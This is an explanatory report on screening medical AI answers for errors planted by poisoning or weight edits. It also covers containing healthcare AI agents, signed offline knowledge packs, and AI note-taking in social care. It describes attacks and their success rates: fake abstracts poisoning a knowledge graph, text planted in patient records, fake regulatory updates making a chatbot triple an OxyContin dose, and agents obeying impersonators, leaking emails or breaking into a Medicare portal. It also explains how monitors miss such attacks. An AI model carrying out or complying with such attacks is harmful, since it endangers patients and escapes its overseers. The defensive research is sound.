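Precision depends on how many harmful passages a test contains, so a hospital needs the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless passages that the screen flags. The supplement doesn't state it, but its other figures determine it. For every 100 harmful passages, the screen caught 91.9 and missed 8.1. A precision of 80.3 per cent means that it also raised

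91.9 × 19.7 / 80.3 = 22.5 false alarms

which makes 30.6 errors in all. Accuracy was 78.1 per cent, so errors were 21.9 per cent of the passages, and the test must have contained 30.6 / 0.219, or about 140, passages for every 100 harmful ones. The other 40 were harmless. The screen flagged 22.5 of those 40, or 56 per cent.

The table applies the rates implied for three versions of the screen to a hypothetical 10,000 answers from an assistant, 100 of them harmful. The "Manual" version appears to use triples that people rather than GPT-4 extracted. The last version replaces BIOS with the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large American collection that mainly links medical terms to their synonyms.

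| Version | Harmful answers caught, of 100 | Harmless answers flagged, of 9,900 | Flags that are right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS, GPT-4 extraction | 92 | about 5,600 | 1.6 |
| BIOS, "Manual" extraction | 93 | about 2,200 | 4.1 |
| UMLS, GPT-4 extraction | 94 or 95 | about 9,100 | 1.0 |

If 80.3 per cent of flags were still right, about 23 would be false alarms. A pharmacist spending a minute on each of the 5,700 flagged answers in the first row would need about 95 hours.

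The UMLS version catches the most harmful passages because it flags nearly everything. Alber and colleagues found that UMLS contained only about 11 per cent of the true relationships they looked for and had no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it. In a test where 71 per cent of passages are harmful, a screen that flagged every passage would have an F1 score of 83.4, not far below the published 85.7.

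Extracting claims more accurately should reduce the errors. When the researchers tested the lookup on 100,000 triples drawn from the graph, some scrambled to make them false, it scored 99.3, so most of the errors must come from extracting the claims and from true facts that the graph lacks. The false-alarm rate might also be lower for a modern assistant than for small research models, which write less clearly. Neither change would be enough on its own to make routine human review practical. Even at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the 10,000 answers would produce 495 false alarms and 92 correct ones.

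### Three edits the screen would have to catch

The screen checks only the answer, so in principle it should catch a false fact from an edited model as readily as one from a poisoned model, but this has not been tested directly. Alber and colleagues used only poisoned models, and Mao and colleagues tried only edit classifiers and reversal against malicious edits. The 1,025 false statements from Han and colleagues would make a convenient test set, since many already have the form of a triple.

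The result for an edited model would probably be below 91.9 per cent. A model trained on thousands of false articles may make several false claims in one passage, and the screen needs to catch only one of them to flag the passage. An edited model may make just one false claim, so the 81.3 per cent measured on individual triples is a better guide. The 91.9 per cent must also include some harmful passages flagged for the wrong reason, since the screen flags more than half of all harmless passages too.

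One of Han and colleagues' examples presents beta-blockers as the main treatment for high blood pressure. Beta-blockers do treat it, so the triple "beta-blockers, may treat, hypertension" should be in the graph. The word "main" makes the claim false, but the triple leaves that word out, so the answer would pass the screening.

Another example is the claim that aspirin is safe for all children. The screen could catch this if the graph recorded that aspirin is contraindicated in children with viral infections and the extractor turned "safe" into a relationship that conflicts with that contraindication, but neither is certain.

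The paracetamol edit is the hardest to screen. The relationships that Alber and colleagues list include "may treat", "contraindication" and "has adverse effect", but none for dose. The screen would therefore have no basis for distinguishing 8 grams from 4, and might flag both or ignore both.

A knowledge graph can include doses if its subject is narrow enough. *A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza* describes such a graph, though the system uses it to give the model facts before the model writes its answer. Among 78 pairs of answers, 11 from the model alone contained an unsupported statement, and none from the model with the graph did. For doses in general, a table of maximum amounts would be simpler.

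### What a correct graph still misses

A graph screen checks the claims in an answer, so it can't detect a missing warning. An edit could make a model stop mentioning Reye's syndrome when it recommends aspirin, yet every remaining sentence might be true. Omissions are common even without an attacker. Artsi and colleagues describe a study of 100 emergency visits in which 47 per cent of GPT-4's discharge summaries left out something clinically relevant and 42 per cent contained invented information. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark for which 29 physicians rated possible actions in clinical cases, treats failure to prevent harm, as well as harmful advice, as a safety problem.

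If a trial establishes a new treatment this month, a correct answer about it will fail the lookup until somebody updates the graph. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* warns that curating such graphs is costly and that they can fall behind clinical knowledge. A graph compiled from PubMed can also include treatments that doctors have since abandoned, and an answer recommending one would pass.

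### One fake abstract in 3.8 million

An attacker can also add false information to the graph so that it supports a false answer. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, built a graph from 3,818,528 medical papers, covering 16,468 drugs and 5,379 diseases. Researchers use such graphs to look for drugs that might treat a disease. An attacker can promote a drug by posting a fake paper on a preprint server from which the graph's makers collect text.

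The attack program Scorpius first picks a link that is missing from the knowledge graph and would raise a drug's ranking without looking suspicious. ChatGPT writes an abstract asserting the link, and a second model trained on biomedical text rewrites it. A single abstract moved 71.3 per cent of the drug–disease pairs tested from the top 1,000 into the top ten.

A simpler experiment in the same paper is more relevant to screening, because the screen checks whether a link exists, not how a drug ranks. The researchers took real abstracts and swapped in the names of a drug and a disease that the graph didn't connect. The software that builds the graph then recorded a relationship for at least 30 per cent of 2,000 such pairs. An attacker who plants a false treatment in a model could use the same method to add a matching link to the graph, so that the answer passes the screen.

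A graph built from peer-reviewed papers was harder to poison than one of the same size built from preprints, and larger graphs with more kinds of entry were also harder to poison than smaller ones. Rare and new drugs were the easiest to promote. A strict filter for suspicious links weakened the attack, but a detector based on GPT-4 missed 78.2 per cent of the fake papers.

These results date from 2024 and concern drug discovery, not the checking of answers, but the problem persists. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) planted false entries in a graph of software code, and nine recent models accepted them in every valid trial with direct questions. Making the graph read-only prevented this tampering, but it would not stop a fake paper from entering through normal updates.

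A fake paper could corrupt both the model and the graph, because developers train models on the same medical literature from which BIOS was compiled. A manually reviewed graph would give a hospital a more independent check, though it would cover fewer facts.

### What newer checkers do with a missing fact

Two later designs also break an answer into claims but treat gaps in the graph differently. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe one, FAITH, in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) combines a graph with a check against retrieved text.

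| Checker | Graph | Claim the graph doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Alber and colleagues | BIOS, reduced | Flagged |
| FAITH | UMLS | Marked "unverifiable" and left out of the score |
| MedRAGChecker | BioPortal or DRKG | Judged on the retrieved text alone |

The newer rules avoid many false alarms, but they also give an attacker a reason to choose facts that the graph lacks.

FAITH uses UMLS, which worked badly for Alber and colleagues. It looks for the shortest path between two concepts, so they don't need to be directly linked. A claim scores higher if the path is short, avoids very general concepts and has relationships close in meaning to the one claimed. Twenty British clinicians rated answers to 16 questions, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.696 with FAITH's scores (1 would be perfect agreement), higher than with any other automatic measure in the comparison. FAITH was less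 good at finding the worst claim in an answer, with an F1 score of 0.62, although that claim was among its five lowest-scoring ones 83.6 per cent of the time. Its performance dropped when the researchers added 20 per cent of random false links to the graph, a cruder kind of corruption than a deliberate attack.

MedRAGChecker starts with a model that estimates the probability p that the retrieved text supports a claim. The graph gives a second score, s. The checker combines them only when the text strongly supports the claim and the graph strongly disagrees, that is, when p is above 0.7 and s below 0.3. Then

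P = σ(β logit p + (1 − β) logit s)

where logit p is log(p / (1 − p)), σ turns the result back into a probability, and β is the weight given to the text.

The example in the paper is almost the aspirin edit. The claim is that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections, and the retrieved passages don't mention Reye's syndrome. The text check gives 0.93, the graph gives 0.05 and the combined score is 0.18, so the checker rejects the claim. Those numbers imply a β of about 0.26:

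0.26 × 2.59 − 0.74 × 2.94 = −1.50, and σ(−1.50) = 0.18

In this example the graph therefore counts for almost three times as much as the text.

Ji and colleagues also measured how much the results depend on the graph's coverage. DRKG, made for finding new uses for drugs, covered 62.7 per cent of the pairs of terms in their claims, and BioPortal, which joins many medical vocabularies, covered 94.2 per cent. For the medical model Meditron3-8B, adding DRKG raised the share of claims marked as contradicted from 14.6 to 27.3 per cent, while BioPortal lowered it to 13.5 per cent. The researchers attribute the rise to false contradictions on claims that DRKG didn't cover. But for another model, Med-Qwen2-7B, DRKG halved the share, so coverage can't be the whole explanation.

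The human evaluation is hard to interpret. On claims where the text check and the combined check disagreed, annotators reportedly sided with the combined check 69.8 per cent of the time and with the text check 63.4 per cent. Those shares can't add up to more than 100 per cent if the two checks disagreed on every claim.

MedRAGChecker's small models run without an outside service, and each claim takes about 0.3 seconds and costs about $0.0004 to check. But the models were weak at recognising contradictions, with an F1 score of 41.3 against GPT-4.1's labels. Ji and colleagues recommend the tool for screening with human oversight, not as a final check.

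### A second model as judge

Instead of a graph, a hospital can use another language model to judge whether an answer is safe. This model can assess doses, omissions and the meaning of a word like "main". It also makes errors of its own, which vary with the model used and the question.

Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, used GPT-5.4-nano as a judge to find answers that were too confident when information was missing. Three clinicians rated a sample without seeing the judge's labels. The judge had flagged every answer they considered unsafe, but also 45 per cent of those they considered safe. At these rates, screening 10,000 answers, 100 of them unsafe, would produce 4,455 false alarms, and only 2.2 per cent of flags would be correct. Alber and colleagues' graph screen has almost the same problem.

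Afrasyab's second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, was less strict than the first. A cautious prompt reduced unsafe answers by 24.7 percentage points when the first judge scored them, and by 13.1 points when the second scored the same answers.

Other model judges were more lenient than clinicians in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), and using a panel of several didn't solve the problem. Even when all the judges agreed, the stricter clinician disagreed with them on about one item in four. GPT-5.5 ranked second for safety when it judged itself and close to last when other companies' models judged it.

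Judges do better on a narrow question. *TAF-MED* (2026) asked GPT-4o to label the safety of answers to people who said they planned to treat themselves. GPT-4o agreed with two physicians on 94.3 per cent of 1,200 answers. Its F1 score was above 0.94 for clearly safe and clearly unsafe answers, but only 0.58 for those in between. *AI Consilium* (2026) concludes that a hospital should test a judge against physicians separately for each thing it will assess, because a judge that checks facts well may not check treatment advice well.

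Some judge models compare an answer with a document instead of relying on their training. *MedVAL* (2025) trains models to check whether a medical text agrees with the material it was based on, and tests them on 840 outputs graded by 12 physicians. This check would catch "8 grams" in a summary of a guideline that gives 4. It needs a source document, so it wouldn't help if the doctor asked a question without supplying a guideline.

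Against a targeted edit, which model serves as the judge matters more than the judge's average accuracy. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) warns that a judge may reinforce errors it shares with models of the same family. As with the judge in KNOX, a copy of the edited model would not help, nor would a different model built on the same edited base. Even a judge from another developer might have learned from the same poisoned web pages.

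## Runtime checks on AI agents in healthcare

Screening a model's output lets a hospital stop a wrong answer before a doctor reads it. An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, may act on a wrong output before anyone reads it if it can query records, enter orders or send messages. A notice from the American agency CISA (2026) reports that on 1 May 2026 six cybersecurity agencies from five countries warned that agents' autonomy brings new risks, including agents gaining powers they should not have. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026 and opened non-public files.

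In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe how twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break agents that had email accounts, lasting memory and the ability to run commands. One agent disclosed 124 email records to an unauthorized person. Another obeyed a stranger who had changed their display name to match the owner's. The eleven cases show that such failures happen but don't measure how often. The researchers also ignored the security advice for OpenClaw, the open-source software that ran the agents, which warns against letting untrusted people message an agent directly.

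*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) presents a design meant to contain agents like these. It covers nine OpenClaw agents at a healthcare technology company whose subsidiaries serve hospital networks. The agents use Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon's cloud. Most of the outside services they need are for writing code, tracking projects and chatting with colleagues, so they probably do engineering and office work rather than advise on treatment.

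### Four barriers around an agent

The first layer isolates the agent from the machine it runs on. Programs normally send requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files or start other programs. A tool called gVisor intercepts these requests and handles them in a substitute kernel. If an attacker tricks the agent into running a harmful command, the command can't reach the host machine or another agent's files. The sandbox adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, a negligible delay compared with the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds the model takes to respond.

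The second layer keeps passwords and access keys away from the agent by storing them in a small companion program, the credential proxy. The agent sends requests without a key, and the proxy adds the key and forwards them. An intruder who takes over the agent can't copy the key and use it elsewhere, but can still send requests through the proxy. To limit the damage, the proxy restricts the number, size and destination of requests.

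The third layer limits each type of agent to a list of approved network destinations, and blocks and logs every other connection. An operations agent can reach Claude, Slack and Telegram but not an attacker's server. Someone has to keep the lists current because online services change their network addresses. The lists also can't stop an agent from leaking data through an approved service, such as in a Slack or Telegram message.

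The fourth layer labels text. The software wraps each incoming message in an envelope that states the sender, channel and time, and the agent has instructions to identify the sender only from the envelope. Quoted messages, chat history and tool output carry an "untrusted" label. The agent also has five standing rules. For example, it must not treat quoted text as a command and should ask the user when in doubt.

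Maiti calls the labels the most brittle layer. Unlike the other three, they work only if the model follows the instructions about them. Maiti reports that labelling made the model follow planted instructions less often but gives no figures.

In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) tested similar measures in medical systems where several AI agents can discuss a case. They added a misleading passage to each patient record and counted how often it turned a correct answer into the attacker's choice. In one system running on Meta's Llama, this happened 60.9 per cent of the time with no defence, 62.0 per cent with markers around the record and 61.1 per cent with a warning in the prompt. With the Qwen model, the rates were 26.8, 27.8 and 18.7 per cent. The warning lowered the rate only with Qwen, and the markers did not lower it with either model.

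Maiti lists unrestricted database queries as a risk, but none of the four layers limits which patient records an agent can read.

### How the nine agents drifted apart

Agents that start with the same settings become different as staff update one machine and forget another, a problem called configuration drift. In the company's fleet, some agents ran version 20.0.0 of Node.js, a program that OpenClaw needs, and others ran 22.22.1. Some machines also lacked security settings that others had, and an attacker can choose the weakest machine. OpenClaw agents can also cause drift by editing their own instruction files. One of those files contains the five rules against planted instructions, so an attacker who diverts an agent might get it to delete those rules.

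The company uses another OpenClaw agent, Tony, to look for these problems. Tony can log in to all nine machines. It searches for exposed keys, checks who can read sensitive files, compares security settings and confirms that every agent has the current rules.

Tony's first audit, on 11 March 2026, produced four high-severity findings on three machines. One machine had 12 keys in a start-up file, and another had an Amazon key in the same kind of file. On two machines, any user could read the file that stored the agent's credentials. Automated procedures removed the keys from the start-up files and corrected the permissions the same day. Four medium-severity findings, about keys in other files, stayed open. The remaining six machines had only low-severity findings or none.

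Maiti doesn't mention replacing the exposed keys. If they weren't replaced, anyone who had copied one could have kept using it. The repair also saved backups of the start-up files, and those backups would still contain the keys.

AI auditors can miss many errors. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) tested whether they could find statements in coding agents' written rules that no longer matched the software. The best model found an average of 49.6 per cent of the 47 real cases per run. It found 80 per cent of the errors that the researcher had planted, so a test with planted errors would have overstated its ability to find real ones. False alarms were rare. If Tony performs similarly, its findings are probably real, but a clean result is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

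An ordinary script can compare version numbers and file permissions without this uncertainty. Maiti suggests non-AI scanners for another reason. Tony has access to every machine, which makes it the fleet's most valuable target. Maiti also proposes giving scanning and repair to separate systems. Tony currently can't change the log of its own actions.

*KYA* (2026) describes a more exact check that hashes 18 settings for each agent, including its standing instructions, tools and model, and alerts an operator when any of them changes. The check doesn't cover changes in how the provider's model behaves, so the hash would probably still match if somebody edited the weights but kept the model's name. Comparing agents with one another wouldn't reveal the edit either if they all used the edited model, since they would all give the same wrong dose.

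### What the company had installed by March 2026

Maiti describes the four-layer design as deployed in the summary but later calls it the "current migration target". The company had actually used three simpler setups, dated 3 February, 16 February and 9 March. The first had no firewall. The table compares the third with the full design.

| Layer | Full design | Setup of 9 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
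| Isolation | A sandbox for each agent | Several user accounts on a machine |
| Credentials | Keys held by a proxy | Keys in files with restricted access |
| Network | Approved destinations for each agent | A filter on domain names and a log of outgoing traffic |
| Labels | Envelopes, labels and rules | Rules only |

Maiti reports results from 90 days of deployment. The dated steps, from the first setup to the audit, cover 36 days.

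Maiti based the claims about stopping attacks on argument, matching the eleven cases from Shapira and colleagues with the layers that should prevent them, and did not repeat any of the attacks. Maiti claims coverage of all eleven cases in the summary and nine in the conclusion, but the detailed list supports eight, plus one in part. Of the other two, one is a matter for the model's provider and one is helpful behaviour that needs no defence.

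This kind of on-paper check is common. In *Securing Agentic AI Systems*, Arora and Hastings (2025) checked a seven-layer framework by comparing it with a catalogue of attack tactics. The company's deployment does show that an audit can find badly stored keys and that staff can automate the repairs.

### Attacks on a report-writing application

In May and June 2026, Kearns ran actual attacks on the medical application whose redesign made poisoning the knowledge base less effective. The application writes reports on hospital visits, including Covid-19 findings from chest X-rays. All the patient records were synthetic.

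In the original design, one agent had every tool, and the application assembled its prompt from data held in the user's browser. All users shared one conversation with the agent, so one user's request could bring up another patient's report. The redesign divides the work among four agents. One routes the request, one looks up the patient, one analyses the X-ray and one writes the report. Each agent receives only the data it needs, calls only the tools on its list and keeps no memory of earlier requests. The server now assembles the prompts.

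A detector also screens each request. It calculates

risk = 0.65 × S + 0.35 × A + L

where S measures how closely the text resembles 55 known attack phrases, A measures how unusual it is and L adds points for suspicious keywords. The system rejects a request that scores 0.70 or more and logs one between 0.40 and 0.70. A crude command with S = 0.8, A = 0.5 and L = 0.2 would score 0.895 and go no further. A false statement in ordinary clinical language might have S = 0.35, A = 0.2 and L = 0, and its score of about 0.30 would not even appear in the log.

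Kearns tested three routes of attack on five small commercial models, with 20 scenarios for each route. Changing the data on its way from the browser worked 59 per cent of the time against the original design. The redesign closed that route because the server no longer takes the prompt from the browser. Text planted in the free-text fields of a patient's record worked 42 per cent of the time against the original and 25 per cent against the redesign. Planted-text and knowledge-base attacks together succeeded in 73 of 200 attempts against the original and 35 of 200 against the redesign. The results depended heavily on the attacker's goal.

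| Attacker's aim | Attempts on each design | Success, original (%) | Success, redesign (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis, through the patient's record | 30 | 76.7 | 73.3 |
| Change the diagnosis, through the knowledge base | 50 | 48.0 | 20.0 |
| Obtain data or hidden instructions | 70 | 12.9 | 4.3 |
| Make an agent misuse a tool | 25 | 28.0 | 0 |
| Replace the report's content | 25 | 40.0 | 0 |

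No attack on the redesign obtained a patient's record. Seven tool attacks that had worked on the original design failed on the redesign. In six of them, the model still attempted the forbidden call, but the tool list blocked it. An attack that produces a false diagnosis needs no forbidden call, because the agent's job is to record the diagnosis. Two scenarios that imitated a doctor's note changed the result with every model in both designs. The detector rejected only 2 of the 20 scenarios that used the patient's record.

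The study is limited because Kearns alone scored the attacks, ran each scenario once per model and sorted the attacks by aim after seeing the results. It also included no attackers who adapted to the defences. Zero successes in 25 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 13 per cent. The redesign stopped 43 attacks that had worked on the original, but 31 of these can't be credited to any one control. The share of accurate reports rose from 72.5 to 86.5 per cent, but each report took 5 to 72 seconds longer.

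Sakib and colleagues offer a defence against the false clinical notes that got past the redesign. After the system answers, a small model sorts the sentences of the record into findings, such as a test result, and judgements, such as a diagnosis. Another model checks whether any judgement supports the answer. If one does, a checker compares every judgement with the findings and medical knowledge and removes the unsupported ones. The system then answers again.

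On exam questions, this defence cut the attacks' success rate from 22–61 per cent, depending on the system, to 4–7 per cent. An attacker who could rewrite the text up to five times still succeeded 27 to 35 per cent of the time. When one system wrote free-text recommendations instead of choosing an option, harmful answers fell only from 26.5 to 14.1 per cent. The defence also removes some true notes, and it can't detect a false finding, such as an altered laboratory value.

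### An 8-gram order that every control allows

None of these experiments involved a targeted edit to a model's weights. Maiti's list of risks doesn't include altered weights, and Kearns assumed that attackers couldn't reach them. But the outcome of such an edit is fairly predictable from how the controls work.

Suppose a hospital gives an agent permission to read charts, enter medication orders and message the ward, and applies all the controls above. Someone has edited the model so that it treats 8 grams as the daily limit for paracetamol. A doctor asks the agent to order the maximum dose, and it enters an order for 2 grams four times a day.

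| Control | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Requests to the operating system | Normal |
| Credential proxy | Number, size and destination of requests | Allowed |
| Network limits | Destination | The hospital's own order system |
| Labels | Who sent the message | A genuine doctor |
| Attack detector | The doctor's words | Harmless |
| Tool list | Which tool the agent calls | Order entry, which it may use |
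| Check on clinical judgements | Judgements in the patient's record | None supports 8 grams, so the answer stands |

The last control fails because it looks for falsehoods in the record, and this one is in the weights.

Containment still limits how many patients the error reaches. If the proxy allows ten orders an hour and a pharmacist notices the mistake after six hours, the agent will have entered at most 60 wrong orders. Restricting the agent to one ward would lower the number further. But each affected patient would still have an order for twice the safe amount.

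Containment is more effective against an edit that changes what an agent does. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) reports edits that altered agents' ethical behaviour. If an edit made an agent try to send patient records to an unapproved server, the network limits would block the transfer, just as they would if a planted instruction had caused it.

To correct the dose, the hospital still needs a source that the model can't alter, such as a table of maximum doses. Kearns proposes that, after the model has finished, ordinary software should add the results from trusted tools to the report and flag any sentence that contradicts them. Kearns has not tested this.

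Doctronic says its AI system for renewing routine prescriptions in Utah already works this way. According to MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026), the company says the system takes each medicine from the patient's records, can't change the treatment and checks doses against outside databases. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that the security firm Mindgard had used fake regulatory updates to make Doctronic's public chatbot triple the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin. Doctronic replied that the Utah system is built differently and never handles controlled drugs. Mindgard could not test that system, so the evidence for its safeguards is the company's own account. In April the state's medical licensing board called for a halt, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026).

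If the safeguards work as described, an edited model could not change 4 grams to 8 when renewing a prescription, but it could still approve a renewal that it should have referred to a doctor.

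## Logistics and social care: a parcel chatbot, offline devices and AI-written case records

The best-known failure of a language model in logistics involved no attacker. In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a customer of the British parcel firm DPD, couldn't get any help from its chatbot, so he asked it for a haiku about "how useless DPD are". According to The Independent's *Delivery firm's AI chatbot swears at customer and criticises company*, the chatbot replied with a poem that was almost a haiku. It also swore at him, and his screenshots drew more than a million views.

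DPD blamed an error "after a system update yesterday" (Fortune, 2024). The firm said it had used an AI element in its chatbot for years and had switched that element off immediately.

In its statement, DPD didn't explain what the update changed. The update may have removed an instruction against swearing or introduced a model that followed customers' requests more readily. A short test with rude and off-topic requests would probably have revealed either fault, and a staged release would have exposed fewer customers to it. A list of forbidden words could have blocked the swearing before Beauchamp saw it. The poem may not have contained a forbidden word, so to block it DPD would have needed a rule that limited the chatbot to the subject of parcels.

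Neither news report describes any of the three protections in operation. DPD treated the update as its own, so a signature check would presumably have accepted it. If DPD tested the update before release, the tests missed the fault, and if it had an output monitor, the monitor did not block either reply.

DPD's loss was mostly embarrassment, but a chatbot's false statement can also cost a company money. The University of Sydney (2026) compares the incident with a case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a policy that did not exist. The airline refused to honour the advice, arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a tribunal rejected that argument and held the airline responsible. A carrier whose chatbot misstated what a parcel may contain could face a similar claim. It would also discover the error much later than DPD did, because a customer has no reason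 to post a screenshot of a rule that sounds right.

### Updating a device that no server can reach

DPD could stop its chatbot as soon as it noticed the problem. A carrier can't stop an assistant on a tablet in a lorry that has no signal, and a home-care service has the same difficulty when its staff visit houses with poor reception. These devices must already hold everything needed to check an update or an answer.

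Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, built such an assistant on a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer about the size of a bank card, and cut its software off from any network. Both work for securagen.ai, which develops commercial software in this field. They used Wikipedia passages, so the study tests the system's mechanisms but not its performance on transport rules or care plans.

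The assistant gets new knowledge in "knowledge packs". A pack contains documents and a ready-made search index, but no model weights. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis prefer packs to new weights because people can read the documents, trace an answer to one of them and withdraw a single pack. A publisher builds and signs the pack elsewhere, and it reaches the device through a brief connection or on a memory stick. The device then checks it:

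1. It reads the manifest, which gives the pack's name, sequence number, expiry date and signing key, the encoder that built the index, and a hash of each file.
2. It looks up the signing key in its own list and refuses the pack if the key is missing or withdrawn.
3. It verifies the signature with that key and no other.
4. It hashes the files and compares the results with the manifest.
5. It refuses the pack unless the sequence number is higher than that of the installed pack.
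6. It compares the expiry date with its own clock, and the encoder with the one it uses for questions.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis compared this full check with a simpler one that tested only the signature and hashes. They tried both on nine kinds of bad update and on one pack that had false content but was otherwise valid.

| Pack offered to the device | Signature and hashes only | Full check |
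|---|---|---|
| Altered passage | Refused | Refused |
| Index from a different build | Refused | Refused |
| Unknown signer | Refused | Refused |
| Older pack | Accepted | Refused |
| Current pack issued again | Accepted | Refused |
| Expired pack | Accepted | Refused |
| Index made for another encoder | Accepted | Refused |
| Signed with a withdrawn key | Accepted | Refused |
| Signed with a withdrawn key, but naming the current one | Accepted | Refused |
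| False content, correctly signed | Accepted | Accepted |

The researchers' first version of the full check failed the ninth test. It accepted a signature from any key on its list, then checked whether the key named in the manifest had been withdrawn. An attacker with an old stolen key could therefore sign a pack with it but name the current key in the manifest. The researchers found the flaw in review, fixed it and repeated all the tests.

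The extra security added almost no time. The full check took 4.55 milliseconds and the simple one 4.53. Loading a pack took about 2.7 seconds. Turning the 950 passages into vectors on the device took almost 29 minutes, which is a good reason to have the publisher build the index.

### Withdrawing a bad pack

If a carrier sends its drivers pack 42 and then finds a false rule in it, the drivers' devices won't reinstall pack 41, because its number is lower. This restriction stops an attacker from reinstalling an old pack with a known error, but it also stops the carrier from rolling back. The carrier has to re-sign the contents of pack 41 as pack 43 and get it to every vehicle.

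Until pack 43 arrives, a driver without a signal still has the false rule. An expiry date can limit the delay, but Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested expiry only when a pack was installed. The software would have to keep checking the date while the pack was in use. With a seven-day limit, no device would answer from the bad pack for more than a week, but a driver out of contact for eight days would also lose the good rules.

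The expiry check also depends on the device's clock, so somebody who can set the clock back can keep an expired pack in use. Sequence numbers don't need a clock, but the device can't use them to detect that somebody is withholding newer packs. The device also keeps accepting a withdrawn signing key, like a withdrawn pack, until it receives notice of the withdrawal. The study did not test whether an attacker could reset the stored sequence number, or what happens if the power fails during an installation.

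### Speed and accuracy on a small computer

The researchers put 300 questions to three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5. The pack contained answers to 100 of them. Another 100 were on subjects the pack covered but were labelled as having no answer in it, and the last 100 were about articles left out of the pack. The assistant should have declined to answer both of these groups. In the table, the first two columns of results cover only the 100 answerable questions. The last column covers every reply the assistant gave after the simpler output checks.

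| Model, passages retrieved | Right answer somewhere in the reply (%) | Reply close to the right answer (%) | Median time per question | Replies that were wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, 3 | 27 | 17 | 10 seconds | 43 |
| 3 billion, 1 | 45 | 19 | 8 seconds | 42 |
| 3 billion, 3 | 75 | 31 | 22 seconds | 37 |
| 3 billion, 5 | 52 | 20 | 36 seconds | 44 |
| 7 billion, 3 | 75 | 74 | 50 seconds | 24 |

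The figures in the last column would probably be better in ordinary use, where fewer than two thirds of questions should lack an answer. Even so, an assistant that gets a quarter of its replies wrong is not fit to decide whether a chemical can be transported. A fifty-second response time is acceptable in a depot but slow during a doorstep delivery. Power is less of a problem. The largest model used about 399 joules per question, so a 50-watt-hour battery (180,000 joules) would last for about 450 questions.

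Retrieving more text didn't always help. The middle model's accuracy fell from 75 to 52 per cent when it received five passages instead of three, although the search found the right passage 98 per cent of the time in both cases. The researchers suspect that the extra passages made it harder for the model to use the right one.

Three local checks followed the model's own decision to answer or decline. The first, a format check, looked for replies that contained a citation and no answer. The smallest model produced these for 90 of the 300 questions. It also gave 27 correct and 23 wrong answers, so treating the 90 empty replies as refusals reduced the error rate from 81 per cent to

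23 / (27 + 23) = 46 per cent

without removing a single false statement.

The second check declined any question whose best match in the pack had a similarity score below about 0.50. It rejected 88 per cent of questions about missing articles but only 28 per cent of questions where the pack covered the subject and lacked the answer. It would probably stop a driver's question about a chemical the pack doesn't mention. It would be much less reliable if the pack described the chemical but left out the quantity limit he asked about.

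For the third check, a small language model estimated whether the retrieved passages supported the answer. It distinguished right answers from wrong ones only weakly and added more than two seconds per answer with three passages.

### A false rule with a valid signature

The last row of the pack table is the most relevant to a deliberate attack. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis chose 30 questions that the middle model had answered correctly, wrote five false passages for each, and signed the result as a normal update. The model then answered none of the 30 correctly, giving the planted answer to 14, declining 15 and getting one wrong in a different way. The false passages repeated the wording of the questions, so they scored 0.80 for similarity and easily passed the second check. Checking the answers against the retrieved text stopped only one of the 14 planted answers.

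This system has a knowledge store, authenticated updates to that store and output checks that run locally. It doesn't validate what the packs contain; the researchers leave that to the publisher. The pack's signature doesn't cover the model, so someone could edit the weights on the device without triggering any of the update checks. A carrier could sign the model file in the same way, though a file of several gigabytes takes longer to deliver and hash.

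Rejecting answers that don't appear word for word in a retrieved passage might protect against edited weights. This check couldn't detect a false passage, but an answer planted in the weights would often be missing from a genuine one. The researchers recorded how often answers appeared in the passages. For the largest model, 96 per cent of correct answers did, so the check would have lost few of them. For the middle model, only 43 per cent did, so it would have lost more than half. The study did not include an edited model, so the protection against edited weights is an inference.

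### Invented statements in case records

Social workers in Britain increasingly record their conversations and use AI tools to write the notes. Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI's effects on society, reports that 85 local authorities were using one such tool in 2025. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, Parker (2026) explains that the tools appeal because social workers spend only around a fifth of their week face to face with the people they support.

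The institute published a study of these tools in February 2026. Oliver Bruff, one of its researchers, described the work in a webinar transcribed in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*. The team held 39 interviews, mostly with social workers but also with council managers and outside experts. The interviews covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland and ran from spring to autumn 2025, according to the advice organisation CASCAIDr (2026). The researchers then grouped the responses by theme, as the law firm Browne Jacobson explains.

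In the most serious error, a tool invented signs of suicidal thinking in a client who, according to the social worker, had never mentioned it. The social worker caught the mistake before it entered the council's system. In Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, another interviewee says that wrong names and a passage about somebody's cat got into a child's file. Bruff adds that one social worker called a tool's language about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

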